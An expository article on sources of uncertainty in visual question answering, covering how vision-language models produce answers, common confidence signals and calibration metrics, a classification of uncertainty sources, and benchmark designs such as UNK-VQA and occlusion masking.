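# Sources of uncertainty in visual question answering: occlusion, blur, unanswerable questions and model-side cues

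## How a vision-language model answers a question, and how its confidence is read

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a text question about an image. Vision-language models (VLMs), which can perform this task, are neural networks that take an image or a video together with text and generate text. A source of uncertainty is a feature of the image, the question, their combination or the preceding text that makes the answer doubtful. For example, a hand may cover the object in question, the photograph may be out of focus, the question may ask for something the image does not show, or earlier text in the conversation may push the model towards one answer.

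Researchers look for doubtful answers using confidence signals, which are numbers they read from a model to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. An uncertainty score is the same kind of estimate, except that a higher score means the answer is less likely to be right. Half a dozen confidence signals are in common use, and they do not all measure the same thing. The differences are easiest to see in a single example, in which a model is given a photograph of a medicine bottle labelled "Take 10 ml three times a day" and asked "What is the dose?" The right answer is 10 ml.

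### From pixels to an answer

Qwen2.5-VL, a family of open-weight VLMs from Alibaba's Qwen Team, is a useful example because the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives the size of every part. The model has a vision encoder, a small connecting network and a large language model. The encoder cuts the image into patches of 14 × 14 pixels and computes a vector of features for each patch. The connecting network joins the vectors of four neighbouring patches and maps them to one vector of the length that the language model uses for words, which is 3,584 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter version. This vector, called a visual token, represents a square of 28 × 28 pixels, so a photograph of 1,120 × 840 pixels becomes 4,800 patches and then 1,200 visual tokens. If the digits of "10" are about 20 pixels high, the evidence for the answer falls within a handful of those squares. Each token also carries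 information from outside its own square, because most encoder layers pass information between patches within a window of 112 × 112 pixels, and four of the 32 layers pass it across the whole image.

The visual tokens then enter the language model's context in the same way as the embedding of any other token, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains in its summary of the architecture. The tokens of the question (words or pieces of words) join them there. From this sequence the language model computes a probability for each of the 151,646 entries in its vocabulary. A decoding program picks one entry, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, until the model produces an end marker. Writing $x$ for the image and question together and $y_l$ for the $l$-th token of the answer, what the model supplies at each step is

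$$p(y_l \mid x, y_{<l}),$$

where $y_{<l}$ stands for the answer tokens already generated. Every token therefore depends on everything before it, including the model's own earlier output. It also depends on any other text in the context. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, point out that language models typically have no explicit way to tell tokens that a third party supplied from tokens that they generated themselves. A sentence such as "The dose is probably 15 ml", placed just before the answer, can shift the probabilities without altering a single pixel.

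The outline of this design has changed little since *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced LLaVA, an early open model that used one trainable matrix to project image features into the language model's word-embedding space. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an introduction to the field, describes LLaVA's visual tokens as a prefix to the text. Later models add routes for visual detail. Qwen3-VL also adds features from three depths of the vision encoder to the hidden states (the internal vectors) of the first three language-model layers, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Its successor, Qwen3.5, still inserts visual tokens among the text tokens and processes both together, according to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), a paper on embedding models built from Qwen3.5.

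### Wrong, uncertain, saying so, abstaining

Discussions of model confidence often conflate four things that can occur separately in practice. One is being wrong, which depends only on whether the answer matches the label on the bottle, so "15 ml" is wrong regardless of the probabilities the model assigned.

A model is uncertain when, for a given image and question, its output probability is spread over answers that differ in meaning. If the correct answer is 10 ml, a model that answers "15 ml" in all ten runs is certain but wrong. A model that answers "10 ml" in six runs and other numbers in the remaining four is uncertain, but right more often than not. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) base their method in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* on this difference between being uncertain and being wrong. They call wrong answers that vary with irrelevant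 details, such as the random seed, "confabulations". They warn that their method does not help with errors a model makes consistently, for instance because it learned a common misconception from its training data.

A VLM generates statements of uncertainty, such as "I think it is 10 ml" or "10 ml, 70% sure", token by token, just as it generates the answer. Nothing in that process forces the words to agree with the token probabilities. Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instinct vs. Reflection*, compared stated confidence with token probabilities in several VLMs on multiple-choice questions and found that the two frequently diverge, with a model stating high confidence in an option to which it gives a low token probability.

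Abstaining means declining to answer, or saying that the answer cannot be determined. A model can abstain in its output, for example by answering "unknown", or the software around it can withhold any answer whose uncertainty score passes a threshold. How often a model abstains in its output depends a good deal on the wording of the prompt. In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026) told twelve VLMs to return "unknown" whenever they could not answer confidently. On MM-Vet, a set of 218 open questions about images, the models abstained on 16.8% of items when the prompt asked for the final answer only, and on 3.3% of the same items when it asked for a detailed and thorough answer. Because the prompt alone can change the abstention rate this much, the rate is a poor measure of a model's uncertainty.

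### Six confidence signals

Suppose that on the bottle photograph the model gives the first token "1" a probability of 0.9 and "5" a probability of 0.1. After "1", it gives "0" a probability of 0.7 and "5" a probability of 0.3. After "10" or "15", it gives "ml" a probability of 0.98 and "millilitres" 0.02. The signals described below summarise such probabilities, check them or do without them.

The sequence probability is the product of the token probabilities:

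$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} p(y_l \mid x, y_{<l}).$$

For "10 ml" the product is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.98, or about 0.62. It shrinks as answers get longer, so "The dose printed on the label is 10 ml" will usually score lower than "10 ml" although it means the same. The usual remedy is length normalisation, which averages the log-probabilities over the $L$ tokens. For "10 ml" this corresponds to about 0.85 per token. Farquhar and colleagues also normalise by length, though they concede that the practice has little theoretical justification in the literature. Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem because the answer is a single option letter. Dang and colleagues rescale the probabilities of the letters so that they sum to one.

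Token entropy takes into account the alternatives as well as the chosen token. At position $l$, with vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$,

$$H_l = -\sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}} p(v \mid x, y_{<l}) \log p(v \mid x, y_{<l}).$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The three positions of "10 ml" have entropies of 0.33, 0.61 and 0.10 nats. One can report their mean (0.34) or their maximum (0.61). The maximum here comes from the second digit, where the probability is split between 10 and 15. In a long answer, the mean hides such a position because it averages in dozens of low-entropy tokens.

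Both of these numbers depend on the temperature $T$, which raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Systems often generate answers at a low temperature to make them stable. At $T = 0.1$, the split of 0.7 to 0.3 becomes 0.9998 to 0.0002, and the entropy at that position falls from 0.61 to 0.002 nats, even though the model and the photograph are unchanged. Seifi and colleagues therefore generate the answer at 0.1 and run the model again at 1.0 only to measure entropy. On short answers, entropy measured at 1.0 separates right answers from wrong ones much better than entropy measured at 0.1.

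Semantic entropy deals with wording. Farquhar and colleagues sample several answers to the same input, group those that mean the same, and compute the entropy over the groups $C_1, \dots, C_K$:

$$SE(x) \approx -\sum_{k=1}^{K} P(C_k \mid x) \log P(C_k \mid x).$$

Two answers share a group if each entails the other, given the question; a second language model makes that judgement. The probability of a group can come from the token probabilities of its members or, where a system does not expose those, from a plain count. Suppose ten samples for the bottle fall into groups of six ("10 ml" in various wordings), three ("15 ml") and one ("5 ml"), roughly what the probabilities above would lead one to expect. Then

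$$SE = -(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 \text{ nats}.$$

Ten answers with one meaning would give an entropy of 0, and ten with different meanings would give $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. If the six correct answers came in three wordings, two of each, counting each wording separately would give an entropy of 1.56. The extra 0.66 would come only from differences in phrasing, which grouping answers by meaning removes.

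The bottle example also shows two weaknesses of the method. If all ten samples are "15 ml", semantic entropy is 0 and the wrong answer looks certain. The grouping also depends on judgement. "10 ml three times a day" entails "10 ml" but not the other way round, so a strict judge puts them in separate groups, which raises the entropy even though the answers don't conflict. Farquhar and colleagues record a case in which a full date and a bare year counted as different answers. Kernel language entropy, one of the variants that Seifi and colleagues test, reduces this problem by replacing the groups with a graph in which two answers can be partly linked. Another variant, VL-Uncertainty, keeps the groups but samples answers using progressively blurred copies of the image and rephrased versions of the question.

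P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced for text-only models, asks for a verdict. The prompt repeats the question, presents "10 ml" as a possible answer and asks whether it is (A) true or (B) false. What counts is the probability the model gives to each option, whichever it would print:

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p(\text{A})}{p(\text{A}) + p(\text{B})}.$$

If the model assigns 0.56 to A and 0.14 to B, P(True) is 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.14) = 0.8. Kadavath and colleagues found that without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) tended to be near 50% and was poorly calibrated. It improved when the prompt also included several other sampled answers for comparison.

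Stated confidence is the number the model writes when the prompt asks for one, such as "confidence: 90". Reading it requires only the model's text output, but it is a coarse measure. In tests by Seifi and colleagues, 80.7% of the usable replies gave the maximum confidence whether or not the answer was correct, and 9.6% of all replies did not follow the format. P(True) is also a form of self-assessment, but a model that would write "100" nearly every time can still assign "true" a probability of 0.6 for one answer and 0.9 for another.

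A probe skips the output altogether. It is a small classifier that takes a hidden state $h$, usually at the last token of the question or of the answer, and returns

$$c = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers fit $w$ and $b$ on questions for which they already know whether the model's answer was right. Kadavath and colleagues trained a related device, which they call P(IK) for "I know": an extra output on the language model, fine-tuned together with the rest of it to predict from the question alone how often the model would answer correctly. A probe is cheap to run once it exists. But it needs labelled examples, and it may learn whatever happened to go with correctness in those examples.

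The other methods need different amounts of computation. Seifi and colleagues count one pass through the model for stated confidence, which comes with the answer, two each for P(True) and the second entropy measurement, and eleven for semantic entropy with ten samples, excluding the computation needed for grouping.

### Ranking and calibration

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), one of two standard ways to judge a confidence signal, measures how well the signal ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. Suppose three correct answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two incorrect ones have 0.7 and 0.3. The correct answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is 0.6 against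 0.7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Confidences assigned at random would give 0.5 on average.

The P(IK) predictor of Kadavath and colleagues, trained on trivia questions, scored 0.864 on other trivia questions but 0.606 on a test of supplying the last word of a passage. Training on a mix of tasks that included this one raised its score on that test to 0.853.

Calibration asks something else: whether the numbers are true as probabilities. If a model attaches 90% to a hundred answers, about ninety should be right. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $N$ answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin $b$ by its number of answers $n_b$:

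$$ECE = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|.$$

If a model answers 60 questions with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 45 right (75%), and answers 40 with a confidence of 0.5 and gets 18 right (45%), the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.05. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the answers gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

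A confidence signal can do perfectly on AUROC and badly on ECE, or the reverse. If a model gives five right answers a confidence of 0.99 and five wrong answers 0.95, every right answer outranks every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1. But the average confidence is 0.97 and the accuracy is 0.5, so with both values in the same bin the ECE is 0.47. A user who believed the 95% would trust all five wrong answers. If all ten answers instead have a confidence of 0.5, the ECE drops to 0, but the AUROC drops to 0.5 because the signal no longer helps pick out the wrong answers.

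Real signals show the same split between ranking and calibration. Across the twelve VLMs that Seifi and colleagues tested, P(True) had an average AUROC of 0.71, among the better results, but an ECE of 0.25. When they converted each signal into an error probability, using a small set of answers known to be right or wrong, every method had an ECE of 0.11 to 0.13. Predicting the overall error rate for every answer gave an equally low ECE, so a low ECE alone is weak evidence that a signal contains any information about individual answers. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), penalises both poor ranking and poor calibration.

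Bad calibration is also easier to fix than bad ranking, because scores can be adjusted without changing their order. Dang and colleagues add a constant to the log-odds of every score, chosen so that average confidence matches accuracy on a set of known cases. Applied to the ten answers above, this turns 0.99 and 0.95 into about 0.70 and 0.30, which lowers the ECE from 0.47 to 0.30 and leaves the AUROC at 1. No such adjustment can fix a bad ranking. If the blurred bottle gets a higher score than the sharp one, it will still have the higher score after the scale is stretched or shifted.

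### Doubt in the data and doubt from missing knowledge

Work on uncertainty often divides it into aleatoric uncertainty, which lies in the data, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with tomorrow's temperature, which no amount of training data can settle, and epistemic uncertainty with the seventh decimal of the square root of 2, which a model may get wrong but could learn. On the bottle, a smudge that leaves "10" and "15" equally plausible causes aleatoric uncertainty as long as the photograph is the only evidence. A sharp label that gives the dose in a pharmacist's abbreviation causes epistemic uncertainty if the abbreviation was rare in the model's training data. The division is not strict, since a second photograph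 would settle the smudged reading as well. The scores also don't distinguish the two kinds, so the 0.90 nats of the worked example could have come from the smudge or the abbreviation. Farquhar and colleagues say that their analysis does not separate them.

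## A classification of the sources, and how to create them on purpose

A person who looks at the photograph, the question and the earlier conversation can often identify what made an answer uncertain, even when the score does not indicate the cause. Classifying the sources by where the uncertainty arises makes that judgement systematic and helps an experimenter see what to change to produce each source on purpose.

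### Four places where doubt enters

We split the input $x$ into an image $v$ and a question $q$, and $c$ is any other text in the context, such as an earlier conversation turn. As before, $y_{<l}$ is the part of the answer the model has already generated.

Uncertainty can come from the image $v$, the question $q$, a poor fit between the two, or the text in $c$ and $y_{<l}$ that precedes the next token.

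Occlusion and blur are image sources of uncertainty. On the medicine bottle, a thumb over "10" hides local evidence but leaves the rest of the label sharp. When the camera misses its focus, the whole picture loses fine detail and keeps coarse shapes, such as the outline of the bottle and the grey block where the text should be. A question source makes the request itself invalid ("What is the those?") or too vague to answer ("How is it?"), whatever the picture shows.

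Uncertainty can also come from a mismatch between the image and the question, even when each is fine on its own. "When does it expire?" is a clear question and the photograph may be sharp, but if the date is on the back of the bottle, the evidence is missing. If the photograph shows two bottles, "What is the dose?" has an ambiguous reference. The last class, the model-side cue, changes neither the image nor the question. The cue can be a sentence in the prompt, such as "The dose is probably 15 ml", or a draft in which the model has already written "The label is hard to read, but".

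| Where doubt enters | Example with the bottle | An edit that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Thumb over "10"; photograph out of focus | Paint over a region; smooth the pixels |
| Question | "What is the those?"; "How is it?" | Scramble the words; remove the specific ones |
| Image and question together | Expiry date on the back; two bottles in view | Ask about something out of view; add a second bottle |
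| Preceding text or output | "The dose is probably 15 ml" before the answer | Insert a sentence, or start the answer for the model |

This scheme combines separate lines of work. *VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) labels real questions by the first three places. The fourth comes from research on text-only models. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (Herbold and Lemmerich, 2026) treats the prompt, the output and a reader's interpretation of the output as one sequence of tokens, and locates uncertainty in the wording of the prompt, the random choice of tokens during generation, and the interpretation. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) instead lists the input, the model's parameters, the token probabilities and the decoding process.

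The four classes do not include the model's parameters or its decoding process. If a model never learned a pharmacist's abbreviation, the gap is in its parameters, and editing the photograph can neither create nor remove it. Experiments on the four sources therefore keep the model and its decoding settings fixed.

Some cases fit two classes. The thumb over "10" is an occlusion, and it also removes the evidence needed to answer "What is the dose?", though "What colour is the cap?" is as easy to answer as before. The missing evidence is the effect of the occlusion on a particular question. An experimenter who painted the thumb in knows that the image is occluded, but with a photograph from a stranger's phone, we may be certain only that the evidence is missing.

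"What is the dose?" is slightly vague because it could mean the amount taken at one time (10 ml) or in a day (30 ml). The vagueness is in the question, but it matters only because this label reads "three times a day". If the label read "once a day", the answer would be 10 ml either way. In "What is the dose? I think it's 15 ml", the second sentence accompanies the question but doesn't change what the user wants to know, so it is better classed as a model-side cue.

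One source can also cause another. Blur may lead a model to write "The label is hard to read", and that sentence then acts as a cue for the text that follows. Separating the two effects requires giving the model the same sentence with a sharp photograph.

### Why ten people give different answers

People's questions about real photographs provide evidence for the first three classes. In *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018) published more than 31,000 questions from blind people, who each took a picture with a mobile phone and recorded a spoken question about it. Ten crowd workers answered each question. Many of the pictures are poor because the photographers could not check them, and many of the questions cannot be answered from the picture.

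The ten answers to a visual question often differ. Bhattacharya, Li and Gurari (2019) studied why in *Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?* They took questions whose answers were not all identical, 29,921 from VizWiz (nearly the whole dataset) and 15,034 from VQA 2.0. VQA 2.0 pairs ordinary photographs with questions that sighted crowd workers wrote to "stump" a "smart robot". For each question, five workers looked at the image, the question and the ten answers, and ticked every reason that applied.

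Six of the nine reasons on the list concern the image and the question:

- a low-quality image (too small, out of focus, or with nothing visible);
- an answer that is not present in an otherwise good image;
- an invalid question;
- a difficult question, which calls for expertise or a lot of effort, such as counting a field of sheep;
- an ambiguous question, where image and question are both sound but together allow more than one reading;
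- a subjective question.

The other three concern the answers. People may use synonyms ("round" and "circular"), choose different levels of detail ("plane" and "Boeing"), or answer an easy question carelessly (listed as "spam").

Bhattacharya and colleagues counted a reason when at least two of the five workers ticked it. They found ambiguity in 81.3% of the questions, differing levels of detail in 72.9%, synonyms in 68.3% and spam in about 1.1%. The shares add up to more than 100% because a question usually has several reasons, most often three. VizWiz and VQA 2.0 had similar profiles, except that low-quality images affected 23.8% of the VizWiz questions and 2.6% of those from VQA 2.0, while difficult questions made up about 3% and 12%, respectively. Missing evidence affected roughly a third of the VizWiz questions and somewhat over a fifth of those from VQA 2.0, estimated from the score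 that random guessing would get at spotting this reason.

The 81.3% figure for ambiguity cannot all reflect doubt about what the picture shows, because ambiguity so regularly occurred together with synonyms and differing levels of detail. In one typical VizWiz case, the question "What is this?" was asked about a picture with several things in it, and people answered "store", "shopping area" and "shopping cart". They disagreed partly about which thing the user meant and partly about which word to use. *VQA Therapy* (2023) recorded which region of the image each answer refers to, and found that questions whose answers point to different regions commonly carry the labels for ambiguity, level of detail and synonyms. These are the three most common labels overall, so the finding does little to separate ambiguous reference from choice of words.

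The overlap between reasons bears directly on the borderline cases. Bhattacharya and colleagues measured how strongly reason $i$ brings reason $j$ with it by

$$\frac{P(j \mid i) - P(j \mid \text{not } i)}{1 - P(j \mid \text{not } i)}.$$

The measure is 1 if $j$ is always present when $i$ is, and 0 if $i$ makes no difference. From invalid questions to missing evidence, it was 0.89 in VizWiz and 0.87 in VQA 2.0. A value of 0.89 would arise, for instance, if evidence were missing for 92% of the invalid questions and 25% of the rest. People seem to tend to blame the question when the picture doesn't contain the answer. From low-quality images to missing evidence, the values were 0.44 and 0.28, although the instructions reserved "answer not present" for good images. So human annotators, too, put cases like the thumb covering the "10" in both classes.

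As another check on whether the classes differ, Bhattacharya and colleagues trained a simple network to predict the reasons from the image alone, the question alone, or both. They scored it by average precision, where guessing scores roughly the frequency of the reason. For low-quality images in VizWiz, the image alone scored 55, the question alone 36, and both together 58. For missing evidence, the image scored 51, the question 55, and both together 62. Low quality is mostly visible in the image, while predicting missing evidence needs both inputs, which fits the classification.

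This evidence is all about people. It shows which features of a picture or question can make an answer doubtful, but a model that doesn't detect blur may be just as confident as it would be on a sharp image. The crowd workers also saw nothing like a model-side cue, so VizWiz provides no evidence for the fourth class.

### Where doubt comes from and whether anything can remove it

Wang and colleagues propose their labels as an alternative to the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, drawing on earlier critics of that division. According to Wang and colleagues, Baan and colleagues (2023) sort uncertainty in text generation along two dimensions, its source and how it manifests, and argue that this is more informative than the older division.

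The four classes cover only the first of these dimensions. A blurred label may lead to ten sampled answers with different numbers, to a hedged "I think it is 10 ml", or to "I can't read it". A question about the expiry date on the back of the bottle could lead to the same three kinds of output. The source therefore doesn't determine which confidence signal will detect the uncertainty, so we need experiments to fill in a table of sources against signals.

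Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), again as Wang and colleagues report them, object to defining epistemic uncertainty as what more information could reduce and aleatoric uncertainty as what nothing could. When a system interacts with its user, the same situation can fall under either definition. As with the smudged label, a phone app that can ask for another photograph could reduce the doubt caused by the thumb, but an app that must answer from one photograph could not.

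Researchers who study text-only models also criticize the two-way split. Ou and colleagues call it too crude because it can hide whether uncertainty comes from noise in the input or from what the model failed to learn. Herbold and Lemmerich drop the split because they find the line between the two kinds often unclear and, for many practical purposes, irrelevant. They add that methods that supposedly separate the two kinds compute the underlying probabilities and entropies in the same way for both.

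These objections count against a strict binary label, but it is still useful to ask whether uncertainty can be removed, because an app has to decide whether another photograph would help. Knowing where the uncertainty enters doesn't answer that question. A thumb over the "10" on a label and a "10" that has worn off are both image sources in the same spot, but a new photograph can fix only the first. Remedies also differ within a single class. Bhattacharya and colleagues suggest taking a new picture when the answer is out of view, but asking a new question when the old one is ambiguous.

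Classifying a source by where it enters gives it a label that doesn't change. The thumb is an image source regardless of what the app can do next. An experimenter can also add it deliberately, which is harder to do with "irreducible uncertainty".

### Clean-perturbed pairs

Suppose a model's entropy is higher on a hundred blurred photographs than on a hundred different, sharp ones. Blur may be the cause, but the blurred photographs may also show more medicine bottles and fewer cats, or come with longer questions. The paired design avoids such differences by comparing each item with an altered copy of itself.

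Let $x$ be a clean item, now including any preceding text, $T$ an operator that makes one kind of change, and $s$ the strength of the change. The perturbed item is $T(x; s)$. For an uncertainty score $u$, the quantity of interest is

$$\Delta u = u\big(T(x; s)\big) - u(x).$$

For blur, $s$ could be the smoothing radius in pixels. For occlusion, it could be the fraction of the label that the thumb covers. For a model-side cue, it could be how certain the wording of the inserted sentence is, from "perhaps 15 ml" to "certainly 15 ml".

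The experimenter should change only one thing at a time. If they blur the label and also insert "The dose is probably 15 ml", either change could cause a rise in $u$, or their effects could cancel out and leave $u$ flat. Herbold and Lemmerich similarly require any uncertainty analysis to state which parts of the process it varies and which it keeps fixed.

Scores that depend on sampling need a further precaution because they vary even when the item hasn't changed. Ten new answers about the untouched bottle may fall into groups of seven, two and one instead of six, three and one, which lowers the semantic entropy from 0.90 to 0.80. Wang and colleagues count how often a score rises from the clean item to the perturbed one, and compare that rate with the rate between two halves of the answers sampled for the same clean item. The second rate can be below 50%, because a pair with equal scores,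 such as two entropies of zero, doesn't count as a rise.

The design can fail in several ways even when the arithmetic is right. The change may be too weak. A black square over an empty corner of the label leaves the dose readable, so the score has no reason to rise. The change may also be too strong. If blur turns the photograph into a brown smear, the model has to notice that there is no label to read, or else guess a common dose. Wang and colleagues used a visualisation tool to choose the strength of their edits by eye, keeping them between no effect and complete failure. That rules out the extremes, but an edit that looks mild to a person may not be mild for a vision encoder that works on small patches. Testing several strengths is safer, because a score that rises steadily with $s$ is harder to attribute to something else than one that differs at a single setting.

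A change in the correct answer is easier to overlook. If the black square covers only the "0" of "10 ml" and blends in with the print, the label reads "1 ml". A model that confidently answers "1 ml" has read the picture correctly, but an experimenter who kept the old answer key would count a confident error. Rewording a question can also change its correct answer. "Which of these is not the dose?" has many right answers, and adding "not" to a yes-or-no question usually just swaps "yes" for "no".

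An edit also leaves traces that a model or a probe may react to. TUBench, a benchmark with questions about tables, makes some questions unanswerable by blanking out cells. To measure such leaks, He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B only half of each item and trained small classifiers on its hidden states to predict whether the question was answerable. On one kind of TUBench question, a classifier reached 99.67% accuracy even though the model was not given the question. It had presumably learned to detect blank cells, which does not help when a real table is incomplete. Accuracy across all of TUBench was 61%, so the problem lies in particular edits.

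A control edit can show how much of an effect is due to the trace the edit leaves. *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability* (Kim, Song and Lim, 2026) compared a mask over the part of the image that the question asks about with a random mask of the same size. The model's confidence in its original answer fell by 0.143 on average with the targeted mask and by 0.026 with the random one, so most of the drop was due to what the targeted mask covered.

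The wording of a question can also reveal its label. On MM-UPD, a multiple-choice benchmark of unsolvable questions, He and Chen reached 90% accuracy from the question and its answer options without the image. This can happen even when no editing program is used. In the study of why answers differ, the question alone predicted missing evidence in VQA 2.0 with an average precision of 59, and adding the image gave 58. People who try to write hard questions evidently phrase them in recognisable ways.

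He and Chen respond with their own benchmark of unedited photographs. They removed the questions whose answerability a classifier could predict from the question alone. On the remaining questions, such a classifier scored 48%, about the same as guessing. The filter would produce roughly this result, because the filter and the test both used features from the same model. A classifier using a different model's features might still be able to predict answerability from the phrasing.

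### An edit is not a label: the case of UNK-VQA

Asking people is the surest way to find out what an edit did. Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2023) did this on a large scale in *UNK-VQA*, starting from VQA 2.0 and leaving out the yes-or-no questions. They applied five edits, two to the question and three to the image, and tried to keep each edited item close to an ordinary one.

*Word replacement* replaces one noun with another of similar meaning, such as "tunnel" with "bridge". A language model, GPT-2-Large, then screens out odd phrasings. The new question is kept only if its negative log-probability is at most 0.4 higher than the original's. If the logarithms are natural, the new question must be at least about two thirds as probable as the original.

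*Semantic negation* adds "not" or "did not" to the verb, or removes a negation that is already there. A similar check on fluency follows.

*Image replacement* keeps the question and changes the picture. It chooses from the 50 images most similar to the original, as measured by image features from the CLIP model, favouring those that share few objects with the original and contain few of the things named in the question and answer. For example, a bathroom with a cat may be replaced by another bathroom with a cat but without the object the question is about. A random picture would be far too easy to recognise as a mismatch. Similarly, Zhang, Ho and Vasconcelos (2023) argue in *Toward Unsupervised Realistic Visual Question Answering* that earlier datasets contain too many unanswerable questions that are unchallenging.

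*Object masking* finds an object named in the question or answer and sets its pixels to zero, leaving a black patch. *Copy-move* fills the same region with a rescaled piece of an irrelevant part of the image, such as the floor.

More than 4,000 crowd workers then judged the edited items. At least three workers judged each item, and the majority decided. Workers who found a question unanswerable picked one of four reasons: the question was unclear, it needed higher-level knowledge, the image lacked something important, or there were several possible answers. Workers who found it answerable chose among three answers: the original one, the one that BLIP, an older model, gave to the edited item, and a random one of the same type.

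Many edited items turned out to be answerable. Guo and colleagues report that masking produced unanswerable questions more often than the other four edits did, but even masking often failed. For each of the five edits, Kim and colleagues drew from the dataset 1,000 items that the workers had judged answerable. These counts are minimums, not rates, because Kim and colleagues wanted equal groups and stopped at 1,000. They count 99,996 items in the full dataset release, whereas Guo and colleagues give its size as 10,000. A masked item can stay answerable if the answer is visible elsewhere in the image. If the "10" on the bottle is covered, for example, a pharmacist's sticker on the cap may still show the dose.

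Among the items that stayed answerable, only 35.7% kept their original answer. For 43.6%, the workers chose BLIP's answer to the edited item. In one example from the data that Guo and colleagues released, a word replacement produced the question "What is the man wearing on his lips?", and the answer changed from "glasses" to "nothing". A model that answers "nothing" with full confidence is right, but it would be marked wrong if the expected answer were "unanswerable" or the original "glasses". Because the workers had only three answers to choose from, the 43.6% is stronger evidence that the old answer no longer fit than that BLIP's answer was exactly right.

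The kind of edit does not reveal the source of doubt either. In the balanced subset of Kim and colleagues, 3,000 of the 5,000 unanswerable items come from the three image edits. Only 1,130 of the 5,000 (22.6%) carry the reason that image edits would be expected to produce, "the image lacks important concepts or information". At least 1,870 of the image-edited items (62%) must therefore have some other reason. The most common reason overall was that the question is difficult to understand (34.9%), followed by a need for higher-level knowledge (23.4%) and several plausible answers (19.2%).

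Some of this mismatch probably arose because the workers judged the edited item. Somebody who sees a bathroom and a question about an object that isn't there may well find the question baffling, and people blamed the question in much the same way in VizWiz. Still, whether an image was masked and whether people found that it lacked the evidence are separate facts, and a study that trains or tests a confidence signal has to choose which one the signal should track.

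UNK-VQA leaks less than the benchmarks with blank cells or telltale options. He and Chen's classifiers reached only 54% when given the question alone and 53% when given the image alone. Noisy human labels would also keep those figures down, so the low scores are weaker evidence of a clean design than they seem.

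## Occlusion: when the evidence is covered

The black patches in UNK-VQA often left a question answerable because they covered an object without covering the evidence needed for the answer. Occlusion removes only local evidence, so its effect depends on the question. In a photo of a medicine bottle, a thumb over the label hides the dose but not the colour of the cap, and it makes "yes" the correct answer to "Is something covering the label?"

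The size of the covered area is therefore a poor measure of an occlusion's strength. In the 1,120 × 840 pixel photograph, a patch of 40 × 30 pixels can hide the "10" while covering only 0.13% of the image. Wang and colleagues' "cutout" edit blackens 20% or 40% of the pixels, more than a hundred times as many as the patch. But because those pixels are scattered over the whole image, parts of every digit survive and the dose may still be readable.

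### Thumbs, patches, bars, crops and masks

A natural occluder is an object in the scene, such as a thumb or a cupboard in front of a chair. It has its own texture and shadows and looks like an ordinary part of the photograph. Most experiments use cruder covers. A randomly placed patch usually misses the evidence. A bar across the full width or height cuts through several objects. A crop removes the margin and may leave no sign that anything is missing, since photographs often cut off objects such as bottles at the edge.

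To cover the evidence in an image, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, locate the object named in the question with a detector and trace its outline with a segmentation model. They then blacken either the outlined object or the whole rectangle around it. Blackening only the object leaves a silhouette, which can still be decent evidence of what the object is, as when a black glove shape appears at the end of a baseball player's arm. Blackening the rectangle removes the silhouette but also hides some of the surroundings.

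A question such as "What is the dose?" names no object to detect. For such cases, Wang and colleagues build a soft mask from the question itself:

1. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, processes the photograph and the question. For each image patch, the program averages the attention between that patch and the words of the question.
2. It rescales these averages to the range from 0 to 1.
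3. It smooths them with a Gaussian kernel, which gives a mask $M$ without hard edges.
4. It darkens each pixel of the image $v$ according to the mask and a strength $s$:

$$\tilde{v} = (1 - sM) \odot v,$$

where $\odot$ means that each pixel is multiplied by its own factor.

Suppose a pixel of white label paper has a brightness of 200 (on a scale from 0 to 255) and the mask there is 0.8. At $s = 0.5$ the factor is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the brightness drops to 120. At $s = 1$ the factor is 0.2, so it drops to 40. A pixel on the cap with the same initial brightness, where the mask is only 0.1, drops to 190 at $s = 0.5$ and 180 at $s = 1$.

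The formula darkens ink and paper by the same factor. If the ink next to that white pixel has a brightness of 30, it drops to 6 at full strength, while the paper drops to 40. The difference between them shrinks from 170 to 34, but the digits are still there. Only a mask value of 1 at full strength erases them, and smoothing tends to pull the peak of the mask below 1. Wang and colleagues used $s = 1$ and did not measure how often people could still answer. CLIP's attention may also fall on the bottle as a whole instead of the line with the dose.

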